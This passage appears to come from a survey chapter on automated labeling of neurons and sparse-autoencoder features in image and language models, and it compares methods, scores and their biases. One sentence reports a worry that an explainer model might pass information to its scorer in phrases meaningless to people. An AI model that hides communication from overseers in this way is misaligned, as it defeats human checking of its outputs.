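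The annotators agreed with one another less than MILAN agreed with them. Average agreement among annotators was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. Part of the difference may come from how the score combines three human descriptions, but a short, common phrase can also be fairly close to all three without describing the unit correctly.

Bai and colleagues, who developed a rival method, found strong evidence for this second explanation. They took 103 units of ResNet-152 on which at least two annotators had roughly agreed, and gave every unit the same label, "depictions". On all three similarity measures they used, this label was on average closer to the human descriptions than the labels from MILAN, CLIP-Dissect or their own method. Similarity to MILANNOTATIONS, including the scores in the table, is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct. Hernandez and colleagues themselves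 call these tests a sanity check.

Bai and colleagues also describe MILAN's labels as very generic. In another test of this, they took each class in three image collections, found the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest to the class name, and measured how well its activation separated that class from the rest (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Units chosen by MILAN's labels scored between 0.59 and 0.65, and those chosen by Bai and colleagues' labels scored between 0.70 and 0.74. The network was the same, so searching by MILAN's labels missed units that matched the classes better. For example, a search for "fish" is unlikely to find a unit labeled "similar color patterns", even if the unit responds to fish.

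Generic labels also affect the uses that Hernandez and colleagues propose for MILAN. They looked for face units in networks trained on ImageNet with and without blurred faces by searching MILAN's descriptions for the words "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth". After inspecting the results by hand, they counted 213 face units in the networks trained on ordinary images and 142 in those trained on blurred ones. Inspection can remove wrong matches, but it can't recover face units that the search missed because MILAN described them as "people".

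Another experiment gives better support for the labels. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random class names. Accuracy rose 4.9 points from 58.8 percent when they deleted 13 units whose descriptions mentioned text, words or letters. When they chose which units to delete from all units, not just the text units, the gain was less than one point.

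### Describe-and-Dissect: generating candidates, then testing them

Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, replaces MILAN's captioner with general-purpose models that have seen far more text. It adds close-up crops of the most active regions to the probing images and proceeds in three steps:

1. BLIP, an image-captioning model, writes a caption for each of the unit's top images.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the captions and proposes five short labels for what they have in common.
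3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws ten pictures for each label. The method runs these through the network and picks a label according to how strongly its pictures activate the unit and how much they resemble the original top images.

The third step is new among the labelers described so far. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect choose a label by how well it fits images collected beforehand. This step generates new images from the label and uses the unit's response as evidence for or against the label. For a unit that responds to blue, pictures generated for "blue objects" should activate it and pictures of a grey sea should not.

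To measure the effect of this step, Bai and colleagues asked people to rate labels for 200 units of ResNet-50 on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Layer | First candidate, without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 4.13 |
| all | 3.84 | 3.97 |

The gain is small, but the selection step may help more than the ratings show, because raters again judged the labels only against the unit's top images.

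In a larger study of the same network, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14. By this measure, MILAN's free descriptions were barely better than Network Dissection's single dictionary words. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they may have put MILAN at a disadvantage by showing raters the images with the highest average activation, while MILAN bases its descriptions on the places where a unit responds most strongly.

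Labels from the general-purpose models have their own recurring wording. The prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo includes two worked examples, one with the answer "red-themed scenes". Of the method's labels for a set of 14 units from the first two layers of ResNet-50, seven use the same construction, including "green-themed imagery", "blue-themed designs" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns". The colors are probably right, since early layers often respond to color. But "scenes" and "imagery" likely come from the prompt, and could lead a reader to think these units respond to whole scenes.

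Captions also limit what the method can find. Bai and colleagues show a unit that seems to respond to animal ears. Captions of animal photographs rarely mention ears, and the unit's final label omitted them but said that the animals were resting.

### Showing images that don't activate the unit

A unit that responds to cardboard boxes may get the label "cat" if cats are sitting in most of the boxes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* addresses this by also giving the explainer, a vision-language model, images that resemble the unit's top images but leave the unit mostly inactive. For each top image, the method uses CLIP to find the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. The explainer then receives a grid of nine top images and a grid of their nine counterparts, and names what appears only in the first grid.

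The study tried this on 200 SAE features of a CLIP model, with three labels per feature. Averaged over several vision-language models, 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when the models were given only the top images. More distinct labels aren't necessarily more accurate, because a model can describe the same thing in different ways. But the labels also predicted the features' activations better for all but one of the vision-language models, by over 18 percent for one of them.

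The label depends partly on the contrasting images. One feature's top images show women in various settings, and most of the counterparts show men, so the models label it "women". If the counterparts had shown women in other settings, the label would have been about the setting. The study identifies this risk in its own word-scoring method. If a unit responds only to cats in boxes and all the counterparts show cats without boxes, the method may choose "carton", which wrongly predicts that the unit fires on empty boxes.

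The study also measured how much generated labels add to a fixed list. It gave four word-scoring methods the roughly 21,000 class names of a larger version of ImageNet, then added the generated contrastive labels. Between 56 and 95 of 200 units got a generated label, depending on the network and the method. The share was much higher for a model trained on skin photographs, where the fixed list contained only eight diagnoses. At least 55 of its 64 features got a generated label, such as "dense scalp hairs", which no list of diagnoses would include. The study used GPT-5.2 for the skin images because the vision-language models from the first experiment had given them generic, non-medical labels.

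### Agents that run experiments

Describe-and-Dissect tests its labels once, whereas an agent can revise a label and test it again. MAIA (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) designs and runs experiments on a unit before giving a final description. As *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains, such an agent can generate or edit images to check, for example, whether a unit responds to an object's color or its shape.

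This takes far more computation per unit than a single pass, so it's impractical for an SAE with thousands of features. Stammer and colleagues first select the features that a classification task needs (34 to 447 of 8,192, depending on the task) and use MAIA to name only those. Some names are very precise, such as "erect pointed animal ear at top of head". A human annotator with 30 seconds per unit would be unlikely to write this, and Describe-and-Dissect missed ears in the example above.

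But experiments don't guarantee the right level of detail. MAIA named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although it also fires on several images that more plausibly show a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues consider the feature consistent but the name too specific, because the feature seems to respond to mechanical fixtures with handles. The activations are also compatible with a feature that responds to two separate things, fuel nozzles and chainsaws.

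### One label or several

The number of concepts a labeler's instructions allow partly determines whether it reports a unit like this as polysemantic. The table compares four sets of instructions. The last column contains guesses at the label each set would produce for the invented unit that fires on cats and dogs but not on rabbits.

| Labeler | Instructions | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN's annotators | one sentence about everything in the regions, which may show several different things | "cats and dogs" |
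| Describe-and-Dissect | one concept of one to five words that covers most of the captions | "pets" |
| Contrastive prompt | three concepts of up to four words, each present in all the top images | "animal", "fur", "four legs" |
| An agent told to join separate concepts with "OR" | as many concepts as the agent finds | "cats OR dogs" |

The contrastive prompt asks for three concepts, but each must apply to every top image, so they can't describe two separate groups. For a unit that fires on cats and suspension bridges, "cat" isn't a valid answer, because only some of the top images show cats. The unit would get a label for whatever the images happen to share, or for only one of the groups.

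Describe-and-Dissect's instructions are looser, and some of its labels join two things, as in "animal and human portraits". But Bai and colleagues report that polysemantic units tend to get a generic label such as "patterned items". They also built a version that keeps several of the best candidate labels and drops any whose CLIP similarity to a better one exceeds 0.81, so this threshold helps determine whether a unit has one label or two.

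An agent allowed to write "OR" in its labels can report a mixed unit directly. An agent that must return a single phrase has to either widen the label to cover both groups or leave one out, and either way the unit looks monosemantic. The option to write "OR" is more useful when the agent can run experiments. For example, if a unit responds to cats and dogs, the agent can test it on a picture of a rabbit. If the unit stays inactive, "pets" is wrong and "cats OR dogs" is the better label.

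But the instruction doesn't specify when two concepts are separate. An agent will use a single term if its vocabulary has one that covers everything the unit fires on, and will otherwise write "OR". For MAIA's feature, "handled mechanical fixture" and "fuel nozzle OR chainsaw handle" could both pass the same experiments, but only the second would count as polysemantic. If researchers estimated how many units are polysemantic by counting the labels that contain "OR", the result would depend on the agent's vocabulary as well as on the network.

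## Language models that explain neurons and sparse autoencoder features

MILAN and its successors describe units in image networks. Language models take text as input, so another language model can read a unit's activity on that text and write the description. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity. This labeler's vocabulary is any short phrase GPT-4 can write, and its matching rule depends on how GPT-4 interprets the phrase.

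### Explain, simulate, score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure in detail. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model. Each excerpt had 64 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron they then took three steps:

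1. They gave the explainer, GPT-4, the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, written as a list of tokens and values, and asked for a short description.
2. They gave the description, without the activations, to a scorer, also GPT-4. The scorer predicted the activation on each token of other excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. They calculated the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a*.

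score = cov(*s*, *a*) / (σₛ · σₐ)

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Take an invented neuron that fires on cats and dogs but not on rabbits, and a single test sentence:

| | The | cat | and | the | dog | ignored | the | rabbit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
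| Predicted from "cats and dogs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "cats" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Predicted from "pets" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.74 |

The most accurate description wins, but only because the sentence contains a rabbit. If it ended with "the postman", "pets" would also score 0.99.

A rule of thumb covers longer tests. Suppose the neuron fires equally strongly on a few tokens out of many, and the scorer predicts either full activation or none. Let *R* be the share of the firing tokens that the description covers, and *P* the share of the tokens it covers on which the neuron really fires. Then

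score ≈ √(*P* × *R*)

Bills and colleagues single out scores of 0.8 or more, which requires *P* × *R* to be at least 0.64. A description can therefore reach 0.8 by covering 64 percent of the firing tokens and no other tokens. Suppose a neuron's top activations are on a cat in four excerpts and on a suspension bridge in a fifth. "Cats" then scores about 0.89, so the neuron counts as well explained by that label even though it responds to two unrelated things.

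The choice of test excerpts matters as much as the formula. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each score is based on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give two reasons for this mixture. Neurons fire so rarely that random text alone may contain almost no activity to predict. A polysemantic neuron may also have no simple description, so Bills and colleagues wanted to see how the method would do if someone had already solved polysemanticity. Testing on the strongest activations comes closer to that situation, but it leaves out much of the behavior that would show a neuron to be polysemantic.

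Bills and colleagues regard replacing the real activations in the network with the predicted ones as the gold standard test, similar to Oikarinen and Weng's stricter test on image units. This takes a lot of compute, and they found that the correlation tracked its results reasonably well, so they mostly used the correlation. They also worried that an explainer might learn to pass information to the scorer in phrases that mean little to people, but they confirmed that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

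### The scores of 307,200 neurons

According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an announcement that shares the paper's title, the method covered all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700, or 0.6 percent. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, report an average score of 0.15 and note that scores fall in deeper layers. Scores also fall steeply for models larger than GPT-2 XL.

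OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, but for some, a free vocabulary allowed explanations that a dictionary of concepts compiled in advance would be unlikely to include. Pichat and colleagues list a neuron that fires on "had" in sentences about how things might have turned out differently, one that fires on "together" only after "get", and one that fires when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5.

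Scores rise slowly as explainer models get stronger. Lee and colleagues used the original prompt to generate descriptions of random GPT-2 XL neurons and scored them all with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Descriptions by GPT-3.5 averaged 0.096 and those by GPT-4 averaged 0.121. A simpler prompt raised GPT-3.5's average to 0.125, so the prompt mattered about as much as the explainer model. OpenAI reports that people write better descriptions than GPT-4, but Pichat and colleagues point out that human descriptions scored low too.

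Human descriptions may score low because most neurons have no accurate short description, or because the scorer fails to use a good one. Atkinson and Feucht note that larger scorers predict better but still do worse than people, so the scorer probably explains some of the low scores. The network's design also matters, since OpenAI raised the scores by training models with different activation functions. This fits Godfrey and colleagues' finding that the ReLU affects how well single units match Broden's words.

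OpenAI notes that a short description may not capture what a neuron represents. The neuron could be highly polysemantic, or it could represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. These cases have very different implications for how the network works, but both produce a low score, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. OpenAI also warns that a description covers only what makes a neuron fire. A neuron that fires on periods might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

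### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing things the description covers. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the examples that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the examples on which the neurons fired. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a sentence containing "Wednesday" but not on one containing "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, higher GPT-4 scores weren't associated with better results on this test (the correlation was −0.1).

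Descriptions that are too broad tend to keep high scores on the ten-excerpt test, because the excerpts may not include the text that would reveal the error. In Huang and colleagues' example, a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5 percent.

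Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses these neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. For a neuron labeled with years, they would give GPT-2 the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value for another year. If GPT-2 uses the neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match. They found no evidence that GPT-2 used the neurons this way. The descriptions may still be accurate about when the neurons fire, but this result weakens the claim that the neurons represent those concepts.

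The test by Huang and colleagues also has a vocabulary problem, because someone has to decide what a description covers. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000. They assumed that it does, and left out sentences on which the description was ambiguous. They conclude that explanations in ordinary language often need explaining themselves.

### Cheaper scores for millions of features

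SAE features need labels too. According to *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Bricken and colleagues adapted the 2023 method to SAE features later that year by having a language model summarize each feature's top excerpts. They worked on a small one-layer transformer. The same group at Anthropic then moved to a full-size commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on its middle layer.

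Templeton and colleagues also used a simpler check on some of these features. Claude 3 Opus graded how well a feature's description matched text that activated the feature, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Because the model saw only text that activated the feature, the grades can show whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the four features they examined this way, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, for their straightforward interpretations.

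Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive at this scale. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, introduced two cheaper scores that need only a yes or no for each excerpt. In *detection*, the scorer reads the description and a mixture of excerpts and predicts which ones activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

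The new scores catch some errors more reliably than others. Suppose the description is "pets" and the feature fires only on cats and dogs. In a detection test, the scorer judges the sentence as a whole, so it correctly says yes to "The cat and the dog ignored the rabbit". Detection exposes the error only in an excerpt that mentions a rabbit but no cat or dog. Fuzzing can expose it in the original sentence, but only if the wrong mark falls on "rabbit" and not on "ignored". Detection also doesn't measure how well a description predicts how strongly a feature fires, or on which word.

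Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, illustrate another problem with yes-or-no scoring using a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A small random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a scorer can be right by always answering "no", whatever the description says. Researchers can avoid this by adding excerpts that activate the feature, but they must then decide how many to add and from which part of its activation range. If they take only the strongest activations and these all concern Socrates, the feature will look monosemantic.

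### One hundred features and one hundred neurons

Templeton and colleagues used the more compute-intensive method to compare SAE features with neurons. They drew 100 of each at random and had Claude 3 Opus describe them, then predict their activations on text it had not used for the descriptions. The features scored significantly higher on average. This result is one of the main pieces of evidence for the claim that SAE features are more interpretable than neurons. In this experiment, "more interpretable" means that Claude 3 Opus predicted activations from its own short descriptions more accurately for features than for neurons.

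Claude 3 Opus explained both the features and the neurons, so one could argue that any weakness in it should have held back both groups equally, and that the gap between them must come from the units themselves. Much of this argument is right. If the explainer were simply bad at describing things, both groups would score low. SAE training also rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, without using an explainer, so the features could not have been optimized to be easy for Claude to explain.

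In another experiment, Bills and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-2's activations that GPT-4 could describe well. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to match the predictions from that description, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found this way in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 explained both, but the search had selected the directions for their fit with GPT-4's descriptions. The high scores show that such directions exist, but not that GPT-2 is organized around them. SAE features are better evidence of how a model is organized because they weren't selected for their scores.

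But the test they share favors units that fire rarely and on one kind of thing, because a unit does well if one short phrase covers most of what it does. SAE training selects for rare firing. A neuron that fires on both cats and suspension bridges may behave as regularly as two SAE features that each fire on one of them, but a single phrase describes it poorly. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activity into parts, writes a separate explanation for each and scores each explanation on new text. Allowing the neurons several descriptions would probably have closed some of the gap. Supporters of SAEs could correctly answer that needing several descriptions is what they mean by calling such a neuron polysemantic.

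The more serious difficulty is that a unit may respond to one thing for which there is no word, and the explainer learned its vocabulary from human writing. If neurons respond to such things more often than SAE features do, they will score lower even if they are no more mixed and the explainer treats both groups alike. The same doubt applies to Network Dissection's rotation experiment, and Godfrey and colleagues partly answered it by repeating the experiment on other networks. The comparison of features and neurons needs its own test, in which a unit can count as consistent without anyone having to describe it.

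The comparison also gives every feature equal weight, however much the model uses it. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. The ten features that fire most often typically account for 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30 percent. A random sample of 100 from a million features has about a one in a thousand chance of including any of those ten. If Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs follow the same pattern, averaging over random features overstates how clear the SAE's account of the model is. Zhang and Wang therefore propose giving dominant features more weight.

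An SAE also leaves out part of the layer's activity. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's activations, so up to 35 percent belongs to no feature and gets no label. A random sample of neurons has no equivalent gap, because the layer's neurons together make up all of its activity. The result supports the claim that a typical SAE feature is easier to put into words than a typical neuron, but scores for 100 features can't show how much of the model's activity the features put into words.

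### Training the explainer on a feature's effects

The explainers described so far are general-purpose models that read excerpts. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to explain features and show it no excerpts. They insert the feature's dictionary vector into the explainer's activations, at a placeholder in a fixed prompt, and the explainer writes a description.

Training has two stages. In the first, the explainer learns to reproduce descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features with machine-written explanations. In the second, it writes several descriptions for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes a few texts to fit each description, and He and colleagues run the texts through the network under study. A description's score is the highest activation any of its texts produces. Direct preference optimization then makes the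 explainer more likely to write the best-scoring description and less likely to write a plausible one that scored lower. He and colleagues run the second stage twice.

The table's main measure is generative accuracy, which tests whether another language model can use a description to write texts that activate the feature, with a maximum score of 100. The three middle columns use Neuronpedia's explanations, written by three different explainers. He and colleagues tested two layers of each model.

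| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

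SAEExplainer leads in every row, even though it learned its first descriptions from GPT-4o mini. However, Claude's and GPT-5's descriptions did slightly better at capturing which inputs activate a feature in the second Gemma 2 9B layer (86.3 against 84.3), and at capturing a feature's effect on the model's output in the second Gemma 2 27B layer.

For one Gemma feature, the gain came from a more specific description. Neuronpedia described the feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", which would lead a reader to expect it to fire on almost any code. A text written from that description didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's description named the Dart programming language, its core library and several of its terms, and a text written from it reached an activation of 135.5. The feature's previous highest recorded activation was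 80.6.

The training score is biased because it counts only the strongest activation, so a description needs just one successful text. For the invented feature that fires on cats and dogs, "cats" would get a full score, and so might "pets" if one of the texts mentioned a cat. For a feature that fires on cats and suspension bridges, "cats" would score as well as a description that included both. The training gives the explainer no reason to mention the second concept, so its labels may make mixed features look monosemantic. The score also doesn't penalize extra detail if the text still activates the feature, which may be why the Dart description is so long.

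### Translating a direction into words

Meng and colleagues' SAEVerbalizer also inserts a feature's dictionary vector into a language model, but trains the model only to reproduce existing explanations. They took the explanations from Neuronpedia and used a language model to keep only features whose top excerpts shared a coherent pattern and whose explanations were specific and well supported. For each SAE, they trained on up to 48,000 feature-explanation pairs and tested on held-out features.

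A second language model judged whether each new explanation agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. The best version, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed on 52.3 percent of features that met the training standard. On two test sets with a stricter standard, it agreed on 56.1 and 80.5 percent. Without this training, the same model agreed on only 1 to 3 percent. Versions built on the 1-billion-parameter model mostly stayed below 20 percent on the first test set. On a second SAE for the same layer, the best version agreed on 64.4 percent of features without further training.

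Meng and colleagues stress that agreement with Neuronpedia's explanations doesn't make a label correct, since those explanations are themselves inferred from excerpts. The verbalizer's label may even be the correct one when the two differ. One feature's strongest activations were always on the word "forever". Its Neuronpedia label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", which wrongly implies that the feature fires on "permanent", while the verbalizer's label was "forever". Another feature's strongest activations were always on "lively", in texts about debates, music and places. Its Neuronpedia label was "energetic social activities and atmospheres", and the verbalizer's was "lively atmosphere", which still doesn't fit the debates.

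The filter kept features without a coherent pattern or a good existing explanation out of both the training data and these test sets, so the percentages don't measure how well the verbalizer handles features that a language model couldn't put into words. The verbalizer also learned its vocabulary and phrasing from the existing explanations, which were written by models that read excerpts, though it reads none itself.

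In two further experiments, Meng and colleagues inserted two dictionary vectors at once. Given one vector for "love and enthusiasm" and one for "coffee and its contexts", the verbalizer wrote "love of coffee". Given "exhaustion and fatigue" and "deadlines and timeframes", it wrote "deadlines and exhaustion". The first answer describes a single, natural idea, although the input was an equal mixture of two separate features. A polysemantic unit that responded to affection in some texts and to coffee in others could get the same label.

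Meng and colleagues also reversed the sign of single vectors, which changed the verbalizer's label from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan" and from "recent events" to "dates and years". They take the regularity of these shifts as a sign that the verbalizer follows the geometry of the directions. However, the method has no cutoff, and it produced ordinary English phrases for these reversed directions even though standard SAEs don't use the reverse of a feature to represent anything.

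## What changes when the explainer, its instructions or its texts change

Rao and colleagues could rename an SAE feature by deleting one word from a word list. An explainer model can write almost any phrase, so it has no such list to edit. Its description of a unit depends on which model researchers choose, which texts they show it and what instructions they give it. They can change any of these without changing the network being described. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of this kind of labeling, reports that the descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and the choice of model.

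### One neuron, four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, changed only the texts. BERT, a language model from Google, represents each sentence as 768 numbers in its final layer, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron, they read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

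Neuron 221 gave a different answer in each of the three collections they describe:

| Collection | Typical top sentence | Apparent concept |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | a question about what a Johnny Cash song means | the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages | Everton entered talks about a new stadium on 16 June 2006 | dated historical events |
| Novels | a man takes a walkie-talkie out of his coat | people taking things out of pockets and bags |

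Someone who had only the Quora questions would have labeled the neuron "song meanings" with some confidence. People described the patterns in their own words, so a fixed dictionary did not cause the mistake. Only the texts differed here, whereas both the images and the list of concepts had changed when Ramaswamy and colleagues got different labels for the same neurons.

Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and marked any pattern they found. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were the ten that most activated a unit or a random draw. Some of the units were "random directions", which are mixtures of all 768 neurons with random weights.

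| Ten sentences that | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| activate a neuron most | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| activate a random direction most | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| come from a random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. That average is probably based on only a few neurons, because the 25 sets in the first row come from all four collections combined.

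The result in the second row is more damaging. Annotators found patterns in random mixtures as often as in neurons, so a pattern among the top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron itself is a natural thing to label. In AlexNet, by contrast, rotating the units removed most of the detectors that Network Dissection had found. Godfrey and colleagues' experiments suggest that one reason for the difference is that BERT's final vector does not come directly from a function like ReLU, which would treat single entries differently from mixtures. The tests also differ, because Network Dissection scores a unit on a whole dataset, whereas the annotators saw ten sentences and could name anything those sentences shared.

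Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns found along random directions to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, and each collection of text occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier can tell from the vector which collection a sentence came from. The sentences farthest along any direction within one region are therefore likely to be close neighbors, and so to have similar meanings. The direction itself doesn't represent what they share, and the sentences farthest along it in another collection are likely to share something else.

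Two measurements support this account. The top sentences were closer to one another when annotators had found a pattern than when they hadn't. A few unusual sentences also recurred across neurons. In the Quora collection, the 1 percent of questions most unlike the rest filled 48 percent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. However, removing these outliers didn't remove the illusion.

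Some of BERT's neurons track the same words in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7 percent by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. The words were mostly ones like "can", "is" and "was", which an annotator would be unlikely to offer as a concept after reading ten sentences.

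The collection of texts therefore limits the labels, much as a vocabulary does, even when the person or model writing them can use any word. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (Mondal, Garodia and colleagues, 2024) derived its vocabulary directly from the texts. It labeled BERT's neurons using only Amazon product reviews. Language models proposed descriptors for the reviews, and clustering reduced these to about two dozen, such as "Color" and "Sound". Each neuron then received the descriptors that were frequent in the 1 percent of reviews that activated it most.

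When Mondal and colleagues repeated the procedure on a second set of reviews, the labels agreed at 95 percent, which they took as a sign that the labels weren't spurious. But both sets were reviews, so the test doesn't show whether the labels would hold on other kinds of text. Neuron 221 might well have passed the same test on two halves of the Quora collection and been called a detector of song meanings both times. Labeled from reviews alone, a neuron that responds to dates of battles could get only a label about products.

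The obvious remedy is to mix the collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its labels may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that predict a specific next word, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general, and it takes its texts from The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. The top examples for its units came from at least two of these datasets. The paper acknowledges that the problem could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

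When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one text collection with its ten highest in another, the ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, all ten activations from one collection were higher than all ten from the other. An explainer that reads only the strongest examples from a pooled dataset would therefore probably often see examples from only one collection and write a single confident label.

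### Five descriptions instead of one

Most explainers' instructions, like those of some image labelers, allow only one description per unit. Kopf and colleagues tested what happens without this limit, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025). Their method has three steps:

1. It runs a large collection of web text through the network and samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of the unit's activations.
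2. It converts each excerpt into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and sorts the vectors into five clusters.
3. It shows the explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster and has it write one description per cluster.

Every unit thus gets five descriptions, and the method computes the average cosine similarity between their embeddings. This score suggests whether the unit is monosemantic (nearly identical descriptions) or polysemantic (unrelated ones).

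OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic". The new descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns, which moved the neuron to the polysemantic category even though GPT-2 XL hadn't changed.

The measure is a sliding scale with no cutoff, so it can rank units but can't show how many are polysemantic or how many change category this way. Kopf and colleagues compared about 60 units from each of four models. Descriptions of the same feature were most alike for SAE features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Descriptions of a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B often differed from one another about as much as five descriptions drawn from unrelated units. There was no consistent trend from early to late layers.

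More descriptions could simply mean more noise, so the accuracy of each one matters. Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts from each description and compared the unit's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The result is the probability that a text written from the description activates the unit more than a random one does, where 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL:

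| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| from the unit's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| from clusters of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| borrowed from other units | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The single description that Bills and colleagues' method had written for each neuron scored 0.64 on average. Kopf and colleagues emphasize that the best of their five descriptions scored 0.85, but choosing the best of five raises the score considerably. Even borrowed descriptions reach 0.65 that way. It is fairer to compare 0.64 with the average score of the new descriptions, which is 0.65. An average new description is about as accurate as the old single one, and there are five of them. If the five really differ, then the old method reported only one of several things that the neuron responds to.

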